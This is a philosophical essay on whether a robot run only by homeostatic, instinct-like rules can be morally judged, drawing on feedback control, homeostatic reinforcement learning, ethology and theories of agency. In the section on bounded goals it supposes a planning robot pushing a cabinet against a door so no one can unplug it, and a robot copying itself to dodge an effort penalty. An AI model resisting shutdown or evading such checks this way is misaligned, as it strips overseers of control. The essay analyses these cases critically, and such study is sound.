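# Can an AI that acts only on homeostatic, instinct-like principles be morally assessed?

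## The question and the terms it needs

A homeostatic system behaves in ways that keep certain internal variables near set values or within bounds. A thermostat is a simple example and a bacterium is a more complex one. Engineers have also built robots that regulate their own battery charge in this way. The behaviour of such systems affects other beings, sometimes greatly. Whether it can be morally judged is a question for the philosophy of action, animal ethics and machine ethics. The question arises most clearly for an artificial system that has no other principle of behaviour. Could such a system do wrong, show ill will, or deserve blame?

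In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry linen. The robot's controller reads only battery charge and internal temperature, and everything the robot does serves to keep both in range. Charging warms the robot, so it then rolls to a cool storeroom at the far end of the corridor. By the time it has cooled, its battery is low, and it rolls back to find a socket. It moves linen only because staff load it at one end and unload it at the other. One night the usual charging point is dead, so the robot goes to the nearest live socket, on an extension lead beside a patient's bed, and begins to charge. The lead cannot supply both the robot and the patient's monitor. The monitor shuts down, the patient's breathing worsens, and no one comes for ten minutes.

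Robots similar to the hospital robot exist. In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) put a small robot in an arena where the charging station was inside a high-temperature region, so the robot had to balance overheating against running out of charge. Coloured lamps marked the places, and the robot associated each colour with its effect on the robot's internal state. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes an agent trained with a reward for staying in homeostasis. It stayed close to its charging stations even though its slow metabolism left it free to explore. The hospital robot differs from the arena robot mainly in having no task beyond its own upkeep.

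Which criticisms of the robot, if any, make sense? People on the ward might say that a terrible thing happened, that the robot is badly made, that it should not have taken that socket, that it cared nothing for the patient, or that it is to blame. If a night porter had plugged a fan heater into the same lead, knowing what else the lead powered, all of these complaints would make sense about him, with "a bad porter" in place of "badly made". It is much less clear how many of them make sense about the robot. Whoever bought a robot with such a controller, or left a monitor on an overloaded lead, may be partly at fault, but that does not settle which complaints apply to the robot.

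### Systems, agents and patients

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes homeostasis in living things as the regulation of essential variables, such as core temperature and sodium level, within narrow bounds. The set point is the value that the system works to restore, and the drive is a number that measures how far the internal variables are from their set points. These terms describe what the behaviour is for but do not specify what sort of rule produces it.

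The hospital robot's rules are instinct-like principles. An instinct-like principle is a built-in rule that links a kind of situation to a kind of response, and that the system did not choose and cannot question. One example is "When charge is low, go to the nearest live socket." A system with such rules may still learn a good deal. The robot in the arena learned what the lamps meant, but it could not question whether charge was worth seeking.

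An action is reasoned when the agent acts on a consideration that it can recognise as a reason, examine and reject. The porter who sees the monitor's plug and decides that his heater can wait is acting in this way, but so is the porter who sees it, thinks about it and decides to warm his feet anyway, so reasoned action can be bad. Kant, and later Christine Korsgaard, based much of their account of morality on this capacity to step back from an impulse.

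Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, recognising them as considerations for or against an act, and changing a decision accordingly. Engineers could give the hospital robot something that resembles the first ability by adding a sensor for medical equipment and a rule to avoid any socket near it, and the monitor would then stay on. But the new rule would work the same way as the charging rule, and just as well if the sensor detected vending machines instead. The controller would still not treat the patient's danger as a reason against any act.

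An agent is something that acts, as a swimmer does when she dives under a wave but not when the wave knocks her over. Theories of agency disagree about what acting requires, and Semler notes that bacteria and simple learning programs count as agents on some minimal theories. A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. On Semler's account, toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts. The philosopher Michael Cholbi (2015) writes that bacteria "definitely aren't moral agents". This need not contradict the minimal theories, since a bacterium could be an agent without being a moral one.

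Philosophers define moral agents in slightly different ways. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, defines them by their accountability for at least some of their conduct. They also have duties, and are therefore open to praise and blame. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), requires the ability to apply impartial moral principles in deciding what ought to be done, and then to choose freely whether to do it. Semler points out that a being might have some of accountability, duty and openness to praise and blame without the others, in which case a single label for all three would hide the differences between them. One sort of moral verdict might then fit a being even if another does not.

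A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally in their own right. Regan uses the term only for beings that are not also moral agents, but in the wider use ordinary adults are both. The standard example of a patient that is not an agent is an infant. If she pokes her father in the eye, she does not wrong him, however much it hurts, but he wrongs her if he hits her for it. Regan says the same of patients, in his sense, who cause acute suffering or even death. Others may have to use force to prevent the harm, but the patient "has not done what is wrong".

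The example of the infant shows that being open to moral judgement and having a claim on others' consideration are separate matters. Moral theories differ on how far the beings that can be judged overlap with those that are owed consideration. Haksar reports that Kantians include only persons in either class, whereas utilitarians extend consideration to every being with feelings, including many that are not moral agents. Haksar doubts that there could be moral agents to whom no one owes anything, except in a weak sense of "moral agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler, however, holds that a being without consciousness could have the capacities that moral agency requires. If that is right, and if only conscious beings have a claim on others' consideration, then a moral agent without such a claim is at least possible.

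Proof that the hospital robot suffers when its battery runs low would bear on how the staff may treat it. It would not by itself show that the robot wronged the patient, just as the infant's capacity for pain does not make her guilty of poking someone in the eye.

### Five kinds of judgement

The complaints from the ward differ in kind, and the differences matter because each kind may require something different of the thing judged.

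| Kind of judgement | The verdict | An everyday example | The complaint about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | What a thing brings about is good or bad | A late frost kills the apple blossom, and that is a bad thing | A terrible thing happened |
| Functioning | A thing is a sound or defective instance of its kind | A smoke alarm that stays silent in a smoky kitchen is a bad smoke alarm | It is badly made |
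| Conduct | What an agent did was right or wrong, permitted or forbidden | Parking across a fire exit is wrong, even for five minutes | It should not have taken that socket |
| Motive | An act shows good will, ill will or indifference | A nephew visits his sick aunt only for the sake of her money | It cared nothing for the patient |
| Responsibility | An agent deserves praise or blame, or must answer for an act | A cook who ignored the note about an allergy must answer for the guest's illness | It is to blame |

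Of the five, judgement of effects applies most widely, even to events for which no moral agent is responsible. A flood that cuts the power to a ward is bad for the same reason as the robot's use of the socket, because patients come to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) uses the term "natural evils" for bad states of affairs that do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, such as hurricanes and toothaches. Calling the night on the ward a disaster is therefore accurate, but it leaves open whether the robot should be classed with the porter or with the flood.

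Ordinary language marks the difference, though not reliably. In *Moral Judgments*, the psychologist Malle (2021) observes that people call virtually anything good or bad, but almost always use "morally wrong" for something intentional. In a random sample of 100 uses of that phrase from a large corpus of American English, he found one that arguably referred to unintentional behaviour. A search of the same corpus found no instances of people asking how wrong "what happened" was. People use "blame" more loosely. A reporter can blame four deaths on a hurricane, for example, though Malle sets this use aside because it has nothing to do with agents. "Responsible" is looser still, and Malle lists causation, obligation, the capacity to make moral decisions, and deserving blame among its meanings. The robot is certainly responsible for the dark monitor in the causal sense, as a flood is for ruined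 carpets, but concluding from this that it deserves blame would skip the question of whether it can be morally assessed.

Malle's own scheme has four classes of judgement that people make when a norm has been broken. His "evaluations" include judgements of effects. His "norm judgements" (this is forbidden) and "wrongness judgements" (that was wrong) both concern conduct, but wrongness judgements also consider the agent's reasons, so they overlap with judgements of motive. In one of Malle's examples, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame, the most demanding class, takes into account causation, intention and reasons, and, for unintended harm, whether the agent could and should have prevented the outcome. The scheme has no separate class for judgements of functioning.

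Some experimental evidence suggests that these are different judgements, not different wordings of one. In one experiment that Malle reviews, participants read about a train that someone could switch to another track, which would save many people but let one die. Researchers asked one group whether switching the train was permissible, and 65% said yes. In a second group, 49% called it morally wrong, though the figure should have been about 35% if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". In another study, people judged a theft in which their mother, a classmate or a foreigner stole $1,000 worth of clothing. Their closeness to the thief changed how bad they thought the theft was, but not how wrong.

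Malle also cites contrary evidence, in which ratings of "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly the same. He suspects that the method blurred the differences, because participants rated actions already performed, and did so on graded scales, whereas people usually judge permissibility before the act and as a yes-or-no matter. His suspicion is reasonable, but he grants that no one has yet made a proper comparison. A more recent review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, concludes that judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character do differ in how much weight they give to what was in the agent's mind and to the outcome.

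All of this describes how people judge the robot. It cannot establish what the robot deserves, since people also get angry at objects such as printers. But it is a reason not to treat "moral assessment" as a single yes-or-no question. If blame depends on whether the agent could have prevented the harm, and badness does not, then finding that a system lacks some capacity may rule out blame without ruling out badness.

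### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about the robot can nevertheless offer one argument against every verdict on the robot itself:

1. Only something that acts is open to moral judgement for what it does.
2. To be open to judgement for an act, an agent must be able to act on reasons that it can examine.
3. A system that runs only on homeostatic, instinct-like principles cannot do this.
4. So such a system is not open to moral judgement for what it does.

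The sceptic does not have to decide whether the robot acts. If its trip to the socket was not an act, the conclusion follows from premise (1) alone, and if it was, the conclusion follows from premises (2) and (3). The conclusion also doesn't rule out judging effects, because that means judging what happened, which the sceptic can agree was bad.

Regan's account of moral patients comes close to premise (2). He argues that because they cannot formulate moral principles or apply them in deliberation, they can do neither right nor wrong. The patients he mainly has in mind are much more capable than the robot. They have beliefs and desires, remember things, act intentionally and have some sense of their own future. If even they cannot do wrong because they lack moral principles, neither can a controller with two readings and a handful of rules. Anyone who thinks Regan is too strict about animals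 and young children has a reason to reconsider premise (2), but not yet a reason to think the robot can be morally assessed.

The premises also leave "judgement" undefined, and it may not mean the same thing throughout. Premise (2) is most plausible when the judgement is blame. It is less obvious when the judgement is only that an act was forbidden or showed indifference, so the argument needs to be tested against each kind separately.

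Denying premise (1) means holding that a thing can be morally judged for what it does even if it does not act, for instance as a sound or defective specimen of its kind. Denying premise (2) means holding that an act can be right or wrong, kind or callous, even when the agent cannot examine its reasons. Anyone who adopts the more inclusive criteria for moral agency that Semler finds in the work of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders can take this position. Denying premise (3) means holding that the power to examine reasons could consist entirely of homeostatic, instinct-like control. Someone might hold this if they accept the old idea, which Stovold and colleagues trace through several writers, that cognition is a highly developed form of homeostasis.

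## How homeostatic and instinct-like control work

The sceptic's third premise was that a system running only on homeostatic, instinct-like principles cannot act on reasons it can examine. This is plausible for a thermostat, but homeostatic control also appears in machines that rewire themselves, in animals that learn to prepare for cold, and, at least in theory, in robots that plan. The premise needs to be tested against these too.

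### Negative feedback

Suppose a room is at 17 °C and its thermostat is set to 20 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller subtracts the measurement from the set point. The result is an error of 3 degrees, which switches on the heater. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and when it reaches zero the heater switches off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response works against the deviation that triggered it. In positive feedback, the response enlarges the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

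Real thermostats usually leave a gap between the temperatures at which they turn the heater on and off, such as 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, so that it does not switch on and off every few seconds. The temperature then stays within a range rather than at one value.

The thermostat responds only to the temperature reading. It will heat an empty house all winter, and if a candle warms the sensor, it will leave the heat off even when the family is cold. It also works only if its one response has the usual effect. If an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner, a cold room will trigger cooling and get even colder, because the thermostat has no other response available.

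### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this sort of reversal. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain why learned behaviour usually changes for the better. A kitten approaching its first fire may spit at it, dab at it or almost walk into it, but later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby was not much concerned with reflexes such as coughing, which are inborn and hardly change with experience, and he saw no difficulty of principle in explaining them.

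Ashby explained adaptation with a principle he called ultrastability, which Di Paolo (2006) describes in lecture slides as a double feedback. An inner loop connects the organism's behaviour with its surroundings, and certain internal settings determine how the organism responds. An outer loop runs through the essential variables, which the organism must keep within bounds to survive. The settings stay the same while these variables are in bounds. When one goes out of bounds, the settings change, and so does the way the organism responds. If the whole system then finds a new equilibrium, it has adapted. Otherwise, the variable goes out of bounds again and the settings change again.

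The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled an electric current to the other units, so each magnet's movement affected the others. If the magnets came to rest near the middle of their range, nothing else happened. If one swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to a new position and changed how that unit responded to the others. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and Ashby had randomly chosen the values that the switches selected. The switches kept changing until they reached a combination that let all four magnets settle. When someone reversed a connection, the magnets swung out of range and the switches began changing again.

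Ashby compared the process to natural selection, because unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones remain. Behaviour can therefore improve without any part of the machine recognising the improvement. But the search can be slow. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) simulated the device inside a robot and found that adding units made it take longer to reach equilibrium, while removing connections between units made it faster. An animal with many interacting needs could starve before its search ended.

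### Reward as a fall in drive

A system can search faster if it keeps a record of what has helped. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by giving an agent a number called the reward after each action and adjusting the agent's behaviour so it collects more reward over time. Usually the programmer decides what earns reward. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) proposed calculating the reward from the agent's internal state.

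Simple feedback has three weaknesses as an account of animal behavior. Animals eat and drink before any deficit is detectable. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight into the stomach, although both feed them. And even if an error signal prompts an animal to eat, it does not provide a way to find food.

In their model, the simplest version of the drive for a single variable, such as an energy level h with a set point of 10, is the distance D = |10 − h|. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

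reward = D before − D after

The reward for a meal depends on the agent's energy level when it eats. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3 to the energy level. At level 4, the meal reduces the drive from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. At level 9, the meal takes the level past the set point to 12 and increases the drive from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1. At level 8.5, the meal takes the agent from 1.5 below the set point to 1.5 above it, so the reward is zero.

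For several variables, the model combines the deviations into one number:

D = (|deviation 1|ⁿ + |deviation 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses an n larger than m, and an m larger than 1. Making n larger than m gives large deviations extra weight, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. For example, if the drive is the square of the deviation, the meal of 3 gives a reward of 27 at level 4 and 45 at level 1. If the drive is just the deviation, the reward is 3 at both levels. Making m larger than 1 means that a severe need of one kind reduces the reward for meeting another, which fits the evidence that thirst weakens rats' efforts to get food. A hospital robot with such a drive would get less reward from charging while it was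 badly overheated.

An agent that learns from this reward might seem to have two separate objectives, collecting reward and staying near its set points. Keramati and Gutkin prove that these objectives coincide if the agent discounts the future, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. A discounting agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, the discounted sum of rewards is:

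(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The long bracket is the discounted sum of future deviations. Because the agent cannot change D₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the actions that maximize total reward also minimize this sum. The proof assumes that the agent finishes at its set point, which removes a leftover term at the end of the sum.

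Discounting is essential to the result. If an agent at level 4 with γ = 0.9 eats a meal of 3 on each of the first two steps, its drive falls from 6 to 3 to 0 and stays there, and its discounted reward is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. If it instead loses 3 units, then eats a meal of 6 and then one of 3, its drive goes from 6 to 9 to 3 to 0, and its reward is −3 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.83. Without discounting, both routes earn 6, because the agent regains any reward it lost from a rise in drive when the drive falls again. An agent that didn't discount would therefore be indifferent between the two routes, even if one took it close to starvation.

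The theory also explains how an animal can prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, a cue came before each daily injection of ethanol, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to start warming themselves at the cue. The simulated agents learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced the total deviation over the following day. An ordinary thermostat cannot do this, since it responds only to an error it has already measured.

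### The goose and the wasp

Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, have described behaviour that seems much less adaptable. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen published a study of how the greylag goose retrieves an egg. When a sitting goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back, moving her bill from side to side to stop the egg rolling away. If someone removes the egg after she has begun to pull, she keeps pulling until her bill reaches the nest, but she stops moving it from side to side.

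Retrieving the egg therefore combines two kinds of control. The sideways corrections use feedback from the egg. The egg also triggers the pull, but the pull then runs to its end even without the egg. Ethologists came to call this kind of movement a fixed action pattern. So an instinct-like rule need not involve feedback, although the thermostat's rule, "when cold, heat", does.

The best-known example of rigid instinct is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge described in a popular 1963 book about the brain. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty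 times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett returned to the wasp repeatedly over thirty years, partly because she illustrated a fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too in some less obvious way.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its origin and found that writers' retellings went far beyond the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first reported the experiment in 1879, and the forty repetitions came from one wasp. In a second colony of the same species, a wasp repeated the routine two or three times, then took her cricket straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. In a third colony, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions, without explaining why.

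Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, then tried the test on a local species. Their wasp never needed more than seven repetitions before she dragged her grasshopper straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although a 1931 biology book that was probably his source describes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

In 1985, Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating it and drew the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Brockmann thought it protected the wasp against prey getting stuck when she pulled it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noted that some of them use the visit to turn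 round inside the burrow.

Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep sandy slope try six times to pull a caterpillar into her nest. Each time, she failed to catch it as she turned. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned.

Twelve wasps out of 31 is a substantial share, so the popular story has some basis. But it generalizes a tendency that varies between colonies and individuals to all *Sphex* wasps, and often to insects as a whole. Keijzer concludes that the behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable.

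### Fixed ends and fixed means

The dispute about the wasp concerns her means, or how she provisions her burrow, and leaves open whether her end is fixed. Teschner's wasp found a new way to get a caterpillar into a hole, but this does not show that she could have questioned whether to put it there at all. A system has fixed means if it always responds the same way to the same kind of situation. It has fixed ends if it cannot revise or give up what its behaviour serves to bring about. A thermostat has fixed means and fixed ends, while the homeostat and Keramati and Gutkin's agents have fixed ends but variable means.

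Three versions of the hospital robot separate these possibilities. All three have fixed ends, which are still only charge and temperature.

| Version | What its designers fixed | What experience can change | Why it goes to the bedside socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, with fixed responses | Its set points and its responses | Nothing | A rule sends it to the nearest live socket when charge is low |
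| Robot B, which learns its means | Its set points | What it does in each situation | Using sockets near beds has restored its charge before |
| Robot C, which plans its means | Its set points | Its model of the ward, and therefore its plans | Its model predicts that this socket will restore its charge soonest |

Only robot A has both its goals and its movements set by instinct-like principles. In robots B and C, such principles set only the goals, through a rule like "when a variable is away from its set point, reduce the deviation". Experience or planning determines how the robot reduces it.

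Robots B and C differ in the same way as habits and goal-directed behaviour, which Keramati and Gutkin distinguish. In habitual learning, the animal stores how well an action has worked but not what the action brings about, so when its needs change suddenly, it cannot adjust the stored values without new experience. In goal-directed learning, the animal stores which outcome follows which action, so it can adjust as soon as it updates the value of the outcome. If robot B had always been cool when it charged, it might still head for a socket in a heatwave, until a few bad experiences had changed the habit. Robot C could predict that charging would make it overheat, and wait.

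Robot C might also predict that the monitor will go dark. That prediction would not affect its choice unless a dark monitor affected its own charge or temperature, perhaps by bringing a nurse who would unplug the robot. It might then choose another socket, or just as easily use the same one when the nurses were busy, because it would consider the patient only as a possible cause of interruptions.

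In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Conant and Ashby proved that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it matches the system's structure. They concluded that a brain that regulates well must form models of its environment as it learns. A regulator can match a system in this way without running a model forward to compare actions it has not tried. Robot A's rules may match the layout of the ward because its designers knew the ward, but robot A does not compare possible actions.

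Most existing agents with purely homeostatic ends are research systems, and most of them, like the arena robot of Stovold and colleagues, resemble robot B. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses a neural-network version of the method to simulate feeding. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) train agents in very small simulated worlds, one of them a row of five positions with food at one end. Each agent's energy falls slightly at every step, and its reward is proportional to the reduction in its drive. In some versions, its drive also depends on a partner's energy. Language models in public use work differently. Their developers train them to predict text and then to give responses that score well, and the models do not have to maintain a charge or temperature that determines what they write.

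Robot C is still closer to a proposal. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) outlines a design in which planning itself is homeostatic, but does not implement it. Kelkar uses "homeostasis" very broadly, to include the regulation of emotions, habits, long-term goals and even single thoughts. On this view, someone who fasts despite hunger is still acting homeostatically, because she is regulating a higher-order variable, her resolution to fast. This broad definition would make the sceptic's third premise much harder to defend, because a person who weighs reasons would also count as homeostatic.

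But the proposal achieves this by treating any goal as a variable with a target. A porter who keeps his promise to leave a socket free would then count as holding a variable, promise-keeping, near its target, and we would learn nothing about what a system can or cannot do by calling it homeostatic. Robots A, B and C are homeostatic in a narrower sense, because their variables concern only their own upkeep.

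### Whether bounded ends make for modest conduct

Some people working on AI safety hope that homeostatic goals would make a powerful system less dangerous. They argue that a system that maximises something without limit, such as money or the number of paperclips in the world, always has more to gain, whereas a homeostatic goal has an optimum, and going past it is as bad as falling short. If a system has several such goals, pursuing only one lets the others drift, and larger deviations count for more. Once all its variables are in range, the system has no reason to act. It should therefore be easier to interrupt than a maximiser, for which any pause is a loss.

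Much of this is right about robot A, whose responses stop when the readings return to normal. But the hospital robot endangered a patient by taking only a few minutes' charge. Limiting how much a system seeks therefore doesn't limit the harm it can do in getting it.

It is also doubtful that bounded goals keep a planning system's methods modest, because having enough now doesn't guarantee having enough later. A robot with a full battery can still keep lowering the chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow. If the system acts to reduce future deviations from its set points, as any agent that maximises Keramati and Gutkin's reward in effect does, the set points limit the level it seeks but not the effort it may put into securing that level.

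Much seems to depend on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose that robot C is at its set points, but at every future step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone unplugs it, causing a deviation of 10 for one step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these expected deviations is 0.01 × 10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the robot could remove the risk permanently by pushing a cabinet against the door, it would do so even if this made it overheat by 5 for one step. With γ = 0.9, the sum is only 1, so the robot would leave the cabinet where it was, even though its set points and the danger are the same.

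A designer could discourage barricades by penalizing the robot's effort. One objection is that a robot able to copy or rewrite its own program might avoid the penalty with little effort, by making a copy without it to guard the socket. Defenders of homeostatic design reply that making the copy might damage the robot's other variables, and that a well-designed system would take this into account before acting. They also recommend giving the system many objectives, with diminishing returns from further effort on any one of them. These measures may well restrain a planner, but they protect only what its objectives include, and neither of the hospital robot's two variables measures the patient's breathing.

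A more basic doubt is whether feedback always involves comparison with a set point. Hunger does not obviously fit this pattern. According to Keramati and Gutkin, one region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, combines signals from several hormones that reflect fat stores, carbohydrate supply and how hungry the animal is. The resulting signals affect several processes rather than just one. Such a system may regulate body weight without storing a target weight. On the "settling point" theory, the apparent set point is only the level at which opposing influences happen to balance.

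Keramati and Gutkin answer that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If a system settles at some level, one can write down a function that is lowest at that level, treat the function as the drive, and call that level the set point. This is a fair defence of their equations, and the definition of a homeostatic system does not require a stored target either. It is less useful to a designer who relies on a bound, because the level at which a system settles can depend on what is available around it. In one of their simulations, food that was more appealing but no more nutritious added a constant bonus to the reward for reducing the drive. Agents with access to this food ate past their original set point and stayed above it, as though the set point had been raised.

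## Whether a self-regulating system acts or merely behaves

Negative feedback explains why the hospital robot rolls to the bedside socket when its charge runs low, but not whether going there is something the robot does or something that merely happens, like a person's stomach rumbling. The sceptic's first premise was that only something that acts can be morally judged for what it does. If homeostatic systems never act, it follows without any further premise that they cannot be morally judged for what they do.

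The standard philosophical theory of agency looks unfavourable to self-regulating systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Agency*, it holds that an agent's mental states cause its intentional actions. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out the best-known version, Donald Davidson's. Someone who intentionally flips a switch favours some result, such as lighting the room, and believes that flipping the switch will bring it about. This attitude and this belief together cause the movement. It is hard to attribute either to a thermostat or a bacterium.

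Davidson himself noticed a gap in the theory. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, because he had lost control of his hands. Di Nucci concludes that theories of action should start from control. This approach is more promising for a homeostatic system, which has control but perhaps no beliefs or desires.

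### The spider and the pupil

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it happens, whatever caused it. A walking spider moves its own legs, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls the strings to move them in the same pattern, the spider is not moving them. Spiders presumably don't deliberate or form intentions, so Frankfurt inferred that the difference between acting and being moved cannot depend on those abilities, even in people.

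This inference needs the premise that the difference is the same in spiders and people, as the lecture notes *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* make explicit. Someone could reject that premise by saying that spiders act in one sense and people in another. We would then learn little about human action from spiders, but they would still act in their own sense, and a robot might too.

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when a mechanism is in place to correct it, and when the cause of the need for a correction doesn't also explain the correction. An open window explains why a room cools, but explaining why the heater then comes on requires the thermostat. The mechanism need not ever make a correction. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver who is happy with the way his car is coasting downhill never touches the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene.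 By the same reasoning, a thermostat is regulating a room even if the temperature stays at 20 °C all afternoon and the heater never comes on. Thermostats, bacteria and all three versions of the hospital robot therefore behave purposively.

A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when someone turns on a lamp, but the person does not widen or narrow them. According to Frankfurt, this is because a mechanism guides the movement, and the person cannot be identified with that mechanism. So a purposive movement is an action only if the agent guides it.

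Homeostatic control at first seems more like the pupil than the spider. Both the pupil reflex and a thermostat keep a variable within bounds by a fixed response. But the pupil belongs to a person who can also act, for example by turning on a lamp, and this is why the reflex counts as something that happens to him. A thermostat isn't part of any such agent. One could conclude that the guidance must be the thermostat's own, because there is nothing else it could belong to, or that it belongs to no agent, because the thermostat isn't one. We can't use Frankfurt's test to choose between these conclusions, because applying it requires already knowing what the agent is.

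In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler tries to say when a whole individual guides something and when only a part of the individual does. A jumping spider guides her legs when she walks towards prey, but not when they contract on touching something toxic. Buehler argues that guidance in primates depends on a central system that coordinates other systems by switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in memory and suppressing distractions. He conjectures that every agent has some central structure that unifies its capacities when it acts, though the structure need not be psychological.

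If he is right, a thermostat with one reading and one response has nothing to coordinate. Robot A, whose responses are fixed, has a little to coordinate, because when it is both hot and low on charge, one need must take priority. Robot B coordinates both needs with what it has learned about the ward, and robot C also uses its predictions. We can also distinguish the robots' own movements from those that merely happen to them. A motor cutting out when it overheats resembles the pupil reflex, and a nurse who pushes the robot down the corridor is doing what the boy did with his strings. But when the controller turns the robot round to look for a socket, the movement is more like the spider's walk.

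Homeostatic control can therefore resemble the pupil, if it regulates a part of the system, or the spider, if it directs the whole. The case that robot A acts is weak, though, because its coordination might consist of a single line of code that ranks heat above charge, and Buehler's extension of his account beyond primates is only a conjecture.

### Needs of the system's own

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) takes primitive agency to be coordinated functioning by a whole organism, as opposed to a process in one of its parts, and does not require mental representation. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. The paramecium as a whole does the swimming, even if it represents nothing. A bacterium swimming towards food would probably qualify too. The idea is harder to apply to a robot, whose wheels, battery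 and controller work together but may not form an individual in the sense that an organism does.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a definition in 2009 that covers this point. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises their three conditions, which they hold to be necessary and jointly sufficient for agency:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so its boundary does not depend on an observer.
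- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and the surroundings do not regulate them in the same way.
- Normativity: the system's own conditions of existence set norms that it can meet or fail to meet.

A bacterium plausibly meets all three. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, and powers its swimming with energy from what it absorbs. It can also make mistakes. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they cannot use as food. This counts as a mistake, even though nobody has given the bacterium a target, because a bacterium that never finds usable food will break down.

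A thermostat fails the condition of normativity because its target of 20 °C matters only to the household. If the room falls to 5 °C, the thermostat has failed by the household's standard but is not harmed. If someone turns the dial to 25 °C, a room at 20 °C now counts as too cold, although what the thermostat needs to keep existing hasn't changed. The thermostat arguably lacks individuality as well, since we can choose whether to count the heater as part of it.

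The hospital robot comes closer, because its two variables concern its own upkeep. Without charge it cannot move, and overheating may ruin its battery. But a robot with a flat battery stays intact, and a nurse could recharge it a month later. Its set points also protect it only because someone chose them well. If an engineer mistyped the upper temperature limit, the controller would keep the robot within the mistaken range while heat slowly damaged the battery.

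Unlike the robot's activity, the bacterium's produces and maintains the parts that carry it out. This difference remains even if natural selection shaped the bacterium's rules much as the engineer shaped the robot's. Robots A, B and C therefore all fail the conditions for agency, despite the learning and planning of the last two. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions to current large language models and concluded that they are not agents either.

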